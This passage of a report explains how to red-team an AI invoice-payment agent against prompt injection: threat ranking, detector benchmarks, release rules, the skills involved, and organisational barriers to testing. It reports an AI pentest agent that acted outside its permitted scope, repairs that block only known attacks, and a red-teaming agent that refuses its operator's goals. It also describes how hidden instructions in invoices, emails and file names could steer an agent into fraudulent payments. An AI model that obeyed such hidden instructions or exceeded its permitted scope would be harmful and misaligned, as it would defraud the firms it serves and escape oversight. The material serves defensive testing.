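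Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the setting for randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

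They also found that many of the requests weren't harmful, such as one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The invoice firm could make a similar mistake by counting a payment as a hijacking when the supplier really had changed banks.

The published figures for commercial models don't meet these conditions in several ways. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by the time of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and a buyer can't rank the four from those disclosures. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, with repeated attempts for some. OpenAI reported a single score, which covered one kind of use and known attacks. Google published no injection results, and Meta relied on AgentDojo.

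Even one company's results for one model vary widely with the setting. According to the Opus 5 card, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a web browser. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attack attempts in coding tasks, but a 78.6% success rate within 200 attempts when the model operated a graphical interface. A firm that chose a model for its resistance to attacks in coding could therefore underestimate the risk of having it use a supplier's website.

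The tests also change over time. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the ART benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish them. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks, which succeed against Claude Opus 5 at a rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Because the attacks are different, the drop from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.2% doesn't show a twentyfold improvement. Anthropic changed another condition in September. The injection results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 include the effect of a safeguard that can hand a request to an older model, so they may partly measure that model. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the next card, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

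The invoice firm's safest comparison is between two versions of its own agent. The firm can keep the test cases, the number of attempts and the judge the same, and change only the part it wants to evaluate.

### Ranking weaknesses by harm

The firm can rank weaknesses better by multiplying each attack's success rate by the likely loss than by using the success rate alone, because the easiest attack may do the least damage. It should use the upper limit of each rate as well as the best estimate, because an attack that would cause a large loss may still be possible even if it never worked in testing.

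The table applies this to three of the attacker goals from the firm's threat model. The losses and test results are invented, and the limits assume 200 independent runs for each goal.

| Attacker's goal | Successes in 200 runs | Loss per success | Loss per attempt, best estimate | Loss per attempt, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small payment to the attacker | 8 | €940 | €38 | About €66 |
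| A false bank account in the agent's notes | 2 | €12,000 | €120 | About €360 |
| A message that gets a large payment approved | 0 | €60,000 | €0 | About €900 |

Ranked by the final column, the third goal, which never succeeded, comes first, and the goal that succeeded most often comes last. The firm hasn't yet found a weakness to repair for the third goal, but 200 runs were too few for a goal whose success would cost this much, so more testing there is worth the money. The figure for this goal is also too high, because a person still has to approve the payment.

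Money lost per attempt leaves out things that matter, such as how long the damage lasts and how many firms it affects. One published hidden instruction could reach every firm that uses the same agent. A modest loss per attempt also adds up if the attacker can send twenty invoices at no cost. The firm should treat the column as a starting point for a discussion between the developer and whoever is responsible for the accounts.

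### Fixing the agent without fooling the test

The firm can change the model's behaviour, screen what the model reads or restrict what the agent can do. For the first two goals in the table, the obvious choice is to restrict the payment tool to accounts the firm has on file.

Evidence for restricting tool calls is promising but limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, and it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to beat Progent did no better, at 2.6%, but they tried only one such attack and didn't use automated search. They call the result consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat, which seems about right.

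Screening is more tempting because it requires no change to the agent. A detector, usually a small model, reads each tool result and removes anything that looks like an injection. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated 15 detectors in October and found that their scores on familiar attacks were a very poor guide to how they performed on unfamiliar ones.

Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, to collect tool results that were certain to be harmless. Replaying the same calls with attacks planted in the data showed which results an attacker could alter. Liu then set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs and counted the injections it caught. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

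| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks blocked at the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0% |

A firm that tested PIGuard only on BIPIA would wrongly think it had nearly solved the problem. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None of the exact attacks in Liu's BIPIA test appears in that data, but they come from the same source and sit in the same kinds of document. Keeping the exact attacks out of the training data was therefore not enough to make the test fair.

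Training a detector on an attack didn't help much when the attack appeared somewhere new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions were inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. The detectors seem to respond more to the form of a text than to the instructions in it.

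Detectors can still be useful. The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attacks from either benchmark in its public training data. Its developers had trained it on text that resembles what agents read. All the attacks came from fixed lists, so an attacker who adapted to the detector would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

False alarms may worry the invoice firm more. At its default setting, PIGuard gave the highest possible danger score to a tool result that merely confirmed a password change. If the agent reads 30 tool results a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt about a quarter of working days. Liu found that a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict its rate on tool results, and advises testers to measure it on the agent's own tool results. The firm has plenty of these in its logs,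 and running a detector on them costs very little.

### Retesting with fresh attacks

After a repair, the firm should rerun every attack that worked before. This catches failed repairs and later changes that undo them. But the developer has read those attacks and may have written a repair that stops only them, for instance by blocking a phrase. So the firm also needs attacks the developer hasn't seen. It can set aside a third of its attacks at the start, as CAISI did with its tasks, and run a new adaptive search against the repaired agent.

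Kaur's calculations show why the old attacks prove so little. A failed attack is good evidence of safety when it would usually succeed against an unsafe agent and usually fail against a safe one. If it would fail 90% of the time against a safe agent and 10% of the time against an unsafe one, a single failure multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine. But if the developer designed the repair to block that attack, it will fail whether or not the agent has become safer in general, so its failure is no evidence either way.

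The new attacks should differ from the old ones in technique and form. If the old ones hid text in PDFs, some new ones should hide it in the body of an email, a file name or the description in a purchase order. The firm should also send the repaired agent the usual genuine invoices, because a repair that stops every attack may still cost more than the fraud would have if it also stops a tenth of the real payments.

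### Setting a release rule

The firm should write down what counts as good enough before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who want to launch the agent will be tempted to find reasons why each failure doesn't count. Kaur compares safety testing with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led to trials in which researchers must fix the size and criteria in advance.

A rule for the invoice agent might have five parts:

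- **Hard limits:** the payment tool rejects every test payment over 1,000 euros without approval, and every payment to an account that isn't on file.
- **Costly goals:** none of 299 different attacks gets the agent to recommend a fraudulent large payment, and at least 100 of those attacks are new since the last repair.
- **Persistence:** for the remaining goals, no more than 5% of test cases fail within ten attempts.
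- **Ordinary work:** the agent handles at least 95% of genuine invoices correctly and sends the rest to a person.
- **Expiry:** the result lapses when anyone changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the permissions.

The thresholds are judgements about how much loss this firm can tolerate, and another firm would choose different ones. Finding 299 attacks that differ in more than wording will be hard. If the firm can find only 60 and none of them succeeds, it should accept that the upper limit on the attack success rate is still near 5%.

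The rule also needs to cover what happens after a failure. If one of the 299 attacks succeeds, the firm can't just run another 299, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The firm can decide in advance to extend the test after a failure, since one failure in 473 runs supports the same 1% limit as none in 299. Or it can repair the weakness and start again with fresh attacks.

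If the agent keeps failing, the firm can still use it with fewer powers. The agent could match invoices to orders and prepare payments, and a clerk could release them once a day. This would save less time, and the clerk would need to check the bank account on each payment without relying on the agent's summary. Someone other than the developer should decide this, preferably the person who would have to explain the loss of 18,800 euros.

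## What skills the work demands and how far software replaces them

To apply its release rule, the invoice firm needs someone who understands confidence limits, someone who can read the payment tool's code and someone who knows what a wrong payment costs. The whole test requires five kinds of skill: security analysis, knowledge of how models behave, software engineering, statistics and knowledge of the business. Software can supply part of this expertise, and people can learn some of the rest quickly.

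### The skills behind each step

In the table, "quickly" means within about a week for someone who already works as a developer or in accounts. The division is a judgement based on the invoice agent, because nobody appears to have measured how long these skills take to learn.

| Step | Main skills | Software can supply | People can learn quickly | Remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
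| Scope | Security analysis, knowledge of the business | Lists of known threats | How to pair routes with harmful actions | Which attackers are plausible and which losses matter |
| Build | Software engineering | Simulated tools, logs, resets | How to write realistic made-up invoices | Which parts of the copy must match the live agent |
| Attack | Knowledge of how models behave, security analysis | Known attacks, variants, adaptive search | How to run a toolkit and read its logs | Whether a failed attack is worth pursuing, and what nobody has tried |
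| Bring in outsiders | Security analysis | Bulk attacks | What to ask a provider | Whether the testers looked in the right places |
| Measure | Statistics | Success rates and confidence limits | Why repeating one attack adds little evidence | Which results are independent and what counts as a success |
| Decide | Knowledge of the business, statistics | Estimates of loss, reruns after a repair | How to read an upper limit | How much loss the firm can accept |

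Software helps most with the attack and the calculations afterwards. Many of the judgements in the last column are about the firm, so the people best placed to make them probably already work there, even if they have never tested an AI system.

One person seldom has all five skills because each usually comes from a different job. A security specialist may never have approved an invoice, and an accounts clerk has no reason to know how a PDF reader passes hidden text to a model. Each missing skill leads to a different kind of mistake. Without the clerk, the team may count a supplier's real change of bank as a hijacking. Without the developer, it may record a pass when the agent failed to open the attachment. Without someone who knows statistics, it may treat 40 attacks run five times each as 200 independent results.

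Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, give a similar list for a single tester, whom they call the operator. This person has to understand the target's design, write a threat model, prepare attack data, combine attack techniques, run them from a command line and interpret the raw output. They call the mental effort "overwhelming". They built a product to reduce that effort, so the description suits their purpose, but the list is accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance also assumed an expert user when it evaluated PyRIT.

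Majumdar and colleagues recommend a mixed team in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulations, ethicists examine questions of values, and specialists in the field of use judge what a failure would do in practice. They would also include managers, lawyers and risk staff, because they see red teaming as a way to question a plan as well as a technical exercise. For the invoice agent, a developer, an accounts clerk and a few days of a security specialist's time might be enough.

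### Who does the work and what they lack

The people who do this work have different backgrounds. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people involved in red teaming in China, included employees, outsourced testers, product managers, university researchers and engineers who did red teaming alongside other tasks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Some were students, including an undergraduate who had created a dataset. Neither sample is representative, but both suggest that red teaming is often more a task than a profession.

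Majumdar and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics, and that most tests are in English only. Most AI experts also overlook threats from insiders. At the invoice firm, an English-speaking tester might never send the agent a doctored invoice in Polish, and a tester who thinks only about outsiders would miss the clerk who splits a friend's bill into five payments.

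Nobody seems to count the people who can test AI agents, so the available figures describe the wider security workforce:

- ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey by a professional body, had 16,029 respondents. AI was the skill they most often said their teams needed (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%). The share reporting critical or significant skills needs of any kind rose from 44% in 2024 to 59%.
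- SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats.
- The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates that about 143,000 people worked in cyber security in 2024, with a shortfall of around 3,800.

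The British shortfall is less than 3% of the workforce, which fits the view in the other two surveys that missing skills are a bigger problem than missing people. The organisations behind those two surveys sell training or certification, though, so they benefit when employers worry about skills. "AI skills" is also a broad category that could include using AI to sort security alerts, which wouldn't qualify anyone to attack an invoice agent.

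Employers don't seem to be hiring for these skills as urgently as the surveys suggest they should. In the ISC2 survey, 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in demand, but only 27% of hiring managers were prioritising them. A quarter of respondents said skills shortages had led their organisations to put underqualified or inexperienced people into roles.

A firm can hire expert attackers for a short period, and *Render Before Reading* gives one of the few published prices. The researchers paid seven experts from a specialist company about $20,000 for 144 hours, or roughly $140 an hour. The experts attacked AgentDojo's banking agent and submitted 2,894 injections, of which 386 worked on at least one model. At roughly $140 an hour, 40 hours of attacks on the invoice agent would cost about $5,600. The researchers had already built the environment and an interface where the experts could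 choose a task and a goal, edit the attack and see every tool call. The invoice firm would have to prepare something similar first.

### One operator, three hours and no code

The shortage of experts would matter less if software could do their part of the work. The boldest case that it can comes from a May 2026 paper by Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, the company behind one of the four toolkits that Zhou and colleagues tested. The paper describes an AI agent that does red teaming and can draw on more than 45 attack strategies, 450 "transforms" (changes to a prompt's form, such as translation or role-play) and 130 scoring methods.

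The operator describes a goal in plain language. The agent chooses the attacks and transforms, writes and runs the code, has a model score the replies, and labels each result with categories from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST. The operator can follow up with requests such as "try a different attack". With an ordinary toolkit, the operator would do most of this work by writing code or configuration files.

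In the demonstration, one operator used the agent to attack Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The attacks had 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware, and the agent combined three attack strategies with up to five transforms. It completed 674 attacks in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%.

That rate depends on a generous definition of success. It matches the platform's 573 "findings", but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), along with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The findings rated medium, high or critical total 421, the same as the number of full and partial successes. The other 152 findings, all rated low, therefore appear to be refusals that the platform still counted. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and nobody reports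 checking a sample of its verdicts by hand.

Llama Scout was also an easy target, as attacks without any transform succeeded 80% of the time by the paper's measure. More importantly for a deployer, it was tested as a model on its own, with no mailbox, payment tool or permissions, so the only thing it could do wrong was write something harmful. Dreadnode's toolkit did much worse against the working agent applications in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

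Dheekonda and colleagues claim a reduction "from weeks to hours" in their paper's subtitle, but they didn't time anyone doing the same work by hand. They acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, and that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at social engineering that depends on context, and on new kinds of target with little history of attacks. Invoice agents arguably fall into that last group. He also said the agent sometimes refuses to attack because its underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful.

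Even with these reservations, the demonstration shows that an operator no longer needs to write code to run hundreds of varied attacks on a model. For the invoice firm, that would help most with wording the hidden instruction, but the firm would still have to do the rest of the test's preparation and would have more results to sort through. Help Net Security argues that the valuable skill becomes triage, deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks in a particular setting, and warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security.

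### What penetration testers still do themselves

Penetration testers adopted language models early, so their experience gives some idea of what people will still need to do once software does much of the attacking. For *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, of whom 159 had used language models for the work in the past year. Among those users, 87% said the models still needed some human intervention, and 75% substantially checked the output before relying on it.

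The survey also asked respondents to imagine a system that could do all the technical work by itself. Even then, 85% would keep people involved. The most common reason, given by 65.5% of this group, was to control risk and keep the test within safe limits, followed by checking results (53.5%). Only 40.8% wanted people to make decisions about the attack and understand the environment.

These respondents were volunteers from security communities, and their answers could partly reflect a wish to keep their jobs. But ISC2's *AI pulse survey 2026* (2026) found similar attitudes in the wider profession. Only 26% of its respondents thought AI had reduced the need for basic security skills, and 80% said it was very important to know when to override an AI system's decisions.

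Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 40 testers, matched in pairs by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent, and the other worked without any language model. Each tester was given a list of machines they were allowed to attack and had eight hours to break into an identical copy of a company network. The researchers also ran the same AI agent once on its own. Experts scored every finding by severity.

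| Result | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 testers | 13 testers | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted scope | 2 testers | 15 testers | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

AI made most testers much more productive. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both more findings and a higher score. The agent alone did even better on those measures but never got past the outer part of the network, whereas most testers with AI did. The best individual score, 158, went to a tester without AI, and the group without AI made 16 findings that the group with AI missed, including one rated critical.

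Records of the AI-assisted group contain 1,131 human interventions. In almost half, the person told the agent what to do next, and in more than a fifth, they restricted or stopped it. The restrictions often weren't enough, since 15 of the 20 testers still went outside the scope. Four of them accounted for 87% of the group's out-of-scope actions.

This target was a network of computers, so the result may not carry over to tests of AI agents. The AI agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work. A stronger model might have reached the internal network without help. The problem with scope should still concern the invoice firm, because it can't rely on an instruction to keep attack software within the test copy if the software chooses its own next steps. This is another reason to isolate the copy.

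### Novices, experts and automated attackers

No published experiment appears to have compared how well novices, experts and software attack the same AI agent. Several studies have made part of that comparison, and two of them used agents.

Nasr and colleagues compared competition participants with an automated search on 29 scenarios from AgentDojo. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many attackers with a single run of the software in each scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The competitors ranged from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, but the results aren't broken down by skill, so they don't measure how much it mattered.

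A newer comparison favours software much more strongly. OpenAI trained an attacker model against models that were learning to resist it, then tested it in a copy of the indirect prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues had described. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against agents using GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human competitors.

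The attacker model and the human competitors worked under unequal conditions. The model could test an attack on its target and revise it before submitting, using a detailed record of the target's responses, whereas competitors in the original contest didn't know which model they were attacking. The invoice firm also can't use this attacker, because OpenAI keeps it internal. The full paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports a more practical result. An ordinary GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target.

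In both comparisons, the organisers had already chosen the scenario, the attacker's goal, the place for the injection and the definition of success, so the comparisons measured only skill at the attack step. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or types of attack that the software misses. OpenAI's attack on a real vending-machine agent in its office required similar preparation. The attacker model got the live agent to sell expensive items for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order, but it had first received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and a list of goals.

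Experiments on language models that are not connected to a deployer's tools also give some hints. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,674 users of Dreadnode's training site, where people attack protected language models. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% of the time when they worked manually. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

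That gap probably overstates how much automation would help a novice, because people who can write attack scripts are likely to be more skilled already. The researchers also started by labelling very long sessions as automated and very short ones as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. Even so, the share of users who solved nothing suggests that access to a target and some sample code isn't enough for many beginners.

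*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) isolates the effect of expertise better. It compares jailbreaks that experts assembled from a set of techniques with random combinations from the same set. The experts' versions succeeded more often on every model, but on the two most vulnerable models, both approaches tended to succeed and fail in the same subject areas (correlation 0.93). Random search could therefore identify a model's weak areas, though the experts' jailbreaks gave a better idea of how weak it was. Because both approaches used the same techniques, the comparison couldn't show whether experts would have invented new ones.

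*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public need no expertise in attacks to find failures that specialists wouldn't anticipate, such as unusual uses of a system or problems in other cultures and languages. At the invoice firm, a clerk who has seen real fraud might think of a convincing invoice that neither a security specialist nor an attacker model would produce.

Templates could help such people get started, but the nearest research tested them with an AI model rather than people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the expertise required of participants ranged from none to professional qualifications. They then adapted instructions that five organisations had written for human testers, varying the harm and level of detail to produce 45 versions. An attacker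 model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers ran each prompt against five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than descriptions in between. There were only five original templates, and they also differed in other ways, so it is hard to be sure that the examples or definitions caused these differences. No novices took part and the targets weren't agents, so the experiment can't show whether a template would help an accounts clerk attack an invoice agent.

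The firm can improve an automated search with little effort. The developer can write several versions of the attacker model's instructions, some with sample invoices and some without, and compare how often each succeeds. The check on the payment ledger still has to include the definition of failure, even if leaving it out of the attacker's instructions produces better attacks.

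## What stops organisations from testing their own agents

Even a firm with the right skills may never test its agent. The supplier may forbid attacks, the test may cost more than the likely loss, or the person who reads the report may have no power to delay the launch. Most surveys cover AI security in general and few cover attacks on agents, so it is hard to say how common this is.

### How many organisations test

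In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 40% said their organisation reviewed its tools periodically and 24% said it did so only once. The survey asked whether there was "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools", so even a firm that only emails each supplier a questionnaire could truthfully answer yes. It ran between August and October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders.

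DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's technology department, covered 2,112 UK businesses. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, only 24% (roughly 7% of all businesses) had security practices for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The two surveys are compatible. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that surveys of larger organisations with security staff miss firms with fewer than 50 employees, which make up the overwhelming majority of firms. The British figure also includes firms that were only considering AI and had less reason to have a process yet.

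Survey answers may also depend on who responds. The SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners and 57 senior leaders. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but only 36% of practitioners did. The SANS Institute used identical wording for both groups and treats the gap as a real difference in perception. The difference may be real, but with only 57 leaders, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The survey also found that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work, which means they use AI to attack systems and may never have attacked an AI agent.

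NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2025) reports that 65% of organisations monitor their agents' activity but "few perform red-teaming or behavioral analysis". NeuralTrust sells security for agents. Its sample was also small, at just over 160 security leaders according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* (2025).

A reliable figure for how many organisations attack their own agents is therefore hard to find. The best indirect evidence may be that only 13% of businesses in the DSIT survey had done any penetration testing in the previous year. Firms that use agents are probably larger and test more than that, but a firm that has never had its network tested seems unlikely to start with its agents. Agents are no longer rare in organisations with security staff. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report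 finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals, 64% of whom said their organisations had agents in pilot or production.

### An agent the firm built and an agent it rents

In Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), 300 security chiefs at US companies with at least 3,000 employees picked their two biggest barriers to securing AI. Half chose a lack of expertise, 48% limited knowledge of where their company was using AI, 36% a lack of dedicated tools, 30% unclear testing methods and only 17% budget. Pentera sells security testing, and the question was about securing AI in general, so the answers give only a rough idea of what stops companies from adversarially testing their agents.

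The obstacles also depend on how a firm got its agent. The invoice firm might have built its own, with a developer who wrote the instructions and tools around a commercial model. Or it might pay a monthly fee for an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, and have connected it to the firm's mailbox and bank account.

| Obstacle | Agent the firm built | Agent the firm rents |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer can read the code and logs, but not inspect the model | Firm sees only settings, messages and payments |
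| Permission | Model provider's terms apply | Supplier's terms apply, and perhaps its model provider's too |
| Responsibility | Firm is responsible for everything except the model | Three companies each control part of the agent |
| Test copy | Firm builds one | Supplier has to provide one |
| Later changes | Firm makes most of them | Supplier may make them without notice |
| Pass mark | Firm sets its own | Firm sets its own, but has less evidence to judge by |
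| Authority to repair | Firm can change anything except the model | Firm can change settings or stop using the agent |

### Access and permission

A tester who can't see inside an agent often can't interpret a result. For example, a firm might email its rented agent an invoice containing a hidden instruction to make a payment, and find that no payment goes out. The model may have ignored the instruction, a filter may have removed it, or the agent may have failed to open the attachment. The firm would need the supplier's logs to find out which.

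The same problem affects the firm's most important safeguard, its limit of 1,000 euros. A rented agent may have a settings page where the firm enters the limit, but the page doesn't show whether the supplier's code enforces it or the supplier just adds a sentence to the model's instructions. If the firm had built the agent, its developer could find out in a few minutes by reading the payment tool's code.

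Organisations may also lack permission to test their agents. Terms of service for hosted software and models often forbid customers to probe the system or bypass its safeguards, sometimes with an exception for approved security research. This is reasonable, because a customer's test can look exactly like a real attack to the people watching for abuse, and other customers use the same servers. If the firm built its agent, it would mainly need to check the model provider's terms. A test that uses a doctored invoice and fictional money is unlikely to alarm the provider as much as a request for malware would, but the firm should still ask if the terms are unclear.

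A firm that rents its agent risks more by testing it without knowing whether it's allowed to. The supplier could close the firm's account, leaving its invoices unpaid. In the UK, unauthorised access to a computer is also a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and a subscription to an invoice agent doesn't obviously authorise anyone to attack it. It may also be unclear whether emailing a strange invoice to the firm's own mailbox counts as an attack. A cautious manager might cancel the test because of that uncertainty, even if nobody has refused permission.

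### Three companies and no tester

By the time the rented agent launches, the model maker has tested its model against prompt injection, the agent's supplier has tested its harness on sample invoices, and the firm has checked that the agent pays the firm's vendors. Even if all three did this work properly, nobody has tried to hijack the agent in the setup the firm will use, with the firm's own mailbox, bank account and permissions. Each company can also cite the others' tests as a reason not to do more.

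Responsibility can be just as unclear inside one company. In Pentera's survey, 56% of the executives said several teams shared responsibility for AI security, and only 20% gave it to the security team alone. Sharing can make sense, since the invoice agent needs both a developer and an accounts clerk. But if neither has the job of arranging a test, each may wait for the other.

An incident might not settle who should have tested the agent, either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical system in which several agents plan, look up and approve payments together. When a payment goes wrong, it is hard to work out which component or design choice caused the error, because the logs are fragmented and the decision resulted from many smaller ones. Errors are easier to trace in the invoice agent because it works alone. But if the organisation rents the agent,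 the supplier holds the logs and may be at fault.

### Cost, change and the missing pass mark

The earlier estimate for building a test copy was 11 to 28 person-days, or 5,500 to 14,000 euros at an assumed 500 euros a day. Even the higher figure is roughly a twentieth of the average annual penetration testing budget in Pentera's survey, which was about $300,000. This helps explain why so few of the executives surveyed named money as a main barrier.

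The calculation is different for a mid-sized firm. Suppose its worst plausible loss is a month of small fraudulent payments, or 18,800 euros. To pay for itself, a test costing 5,500 euros would have to lower the chance of that loss by at least 29 percentage points, and one costing 14,000 euros by at least 74. If a fraudulent payment of 60,000 euros is also plausible, the test would have to lower the chance of that loss by only 9 to 23 points, depending on its price. These crude calculations ignore the value of reusing the test copy in later tests. But they suggest that a firm that makes small payments and can install a cheap safeguard, such as paying only accounts on file, may be right to do so and skip the elaborate test.

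A firm that rents its agent depends on the supplier for a separate test account with a payment tool that moves no money. Without one, the firm has to attack the live agent, which risks making real payments and altering records. A supplier that already has such an account for its own developers could probably share it cheaply, but may see no reason to.

An agent may change after it has been tested, for example because it gets a new model or a reworded instruction. This needn't be a serious obstacle if the firm knows about the change, since rerunning the attacks takes little work once it has a test copy. A firm that built its agent usually does know, because it makes most of the changes itself and can often stay on one version of the model until the provider withdraws it. A firm that rents its agent may find out only when the agent starts behaving differently, and until then it could be relying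 on test results from an earlier version.

There is also no agreed standard for passing these tests. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, existing evaluation methods may be sensitive to minor changes in wording, give different results in different scenarios and cover real conditions only in part, which can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The guidance recommends developing better methods but sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks.

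This gives managers a perverse incentive to avoid testing. A test may turn a firm's vague worry about its agent into a document recording that attackers succeeded in 3% of attempts. No authority will confirm that 3% is good enough, and if the firm later loses money, its insurer or customers may ask why it used the agent anyway. A firm that never tested has no such document. The incentive is strongest where nobody agreed beforehand on what result would be acceptable.

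### When nobody can act on what the testers find

*Organization Matters* examines why even a good test can fail to change anything. Of the 17 people interviewed in China, 11 said testing began after the software was finished, and four said it happened just before release. Fixing a serious problem that late is expensive and delays the product. The study identifies three patterns, which it calls organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

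Resistance occurs when testers find a critical weakness and the organisation refuses to make the change needed to fix it. One interviewee helped test a weather prediction system. At first, managers liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. Then the testers got into the system's backend and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The flaw was in the architecture and the defenders could not repair it. The managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

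Inertia occurs when testers find little because of how the organisation works, so the system only appears safe. Testers who work closely with developers learn how the developers trained the model and tend to attack it in predictable ways. One manager told testers to skip any method already described online because the engineers "would have fixed it already", but nobody seems to have checked whether they had.

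The study calls an organisation a "mediocracy" if it is willing to fix problems but stops after the worst ones. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in the industry, so "we'll aim to be the second least". In other organisations, testers worked from lists of banned words. On one government project, they wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce any of 4,000 to 5,000 listed terms. A system could pass that test and still be harmful in ways the list didn't cover.

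The testers also had little power and found it hard to delay a product. One project set six junior testers against 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to agents elsewhere. Seventeen interviews can show that something happens but not how often. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, and five were university researchers. Most worked on systems that generate text or images. The study excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories because the harm there was substandard cloth rather than harmful content, though their experience might have been more relevant to agents that act.

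Resistance probably carries over best to other countries and other kinds of AI system, because it comes from money already spent and a deadline already promised. At the invoice firm, the IT manager may have promised savings by January, while any stolen money would come out of the accounts department's budget. If a test in December finds a serious weakness, the IT manager and the accounts department will interpret the report very differently. Inertia also seems likely whenever a firm's only developer both builds and attacks the agent.

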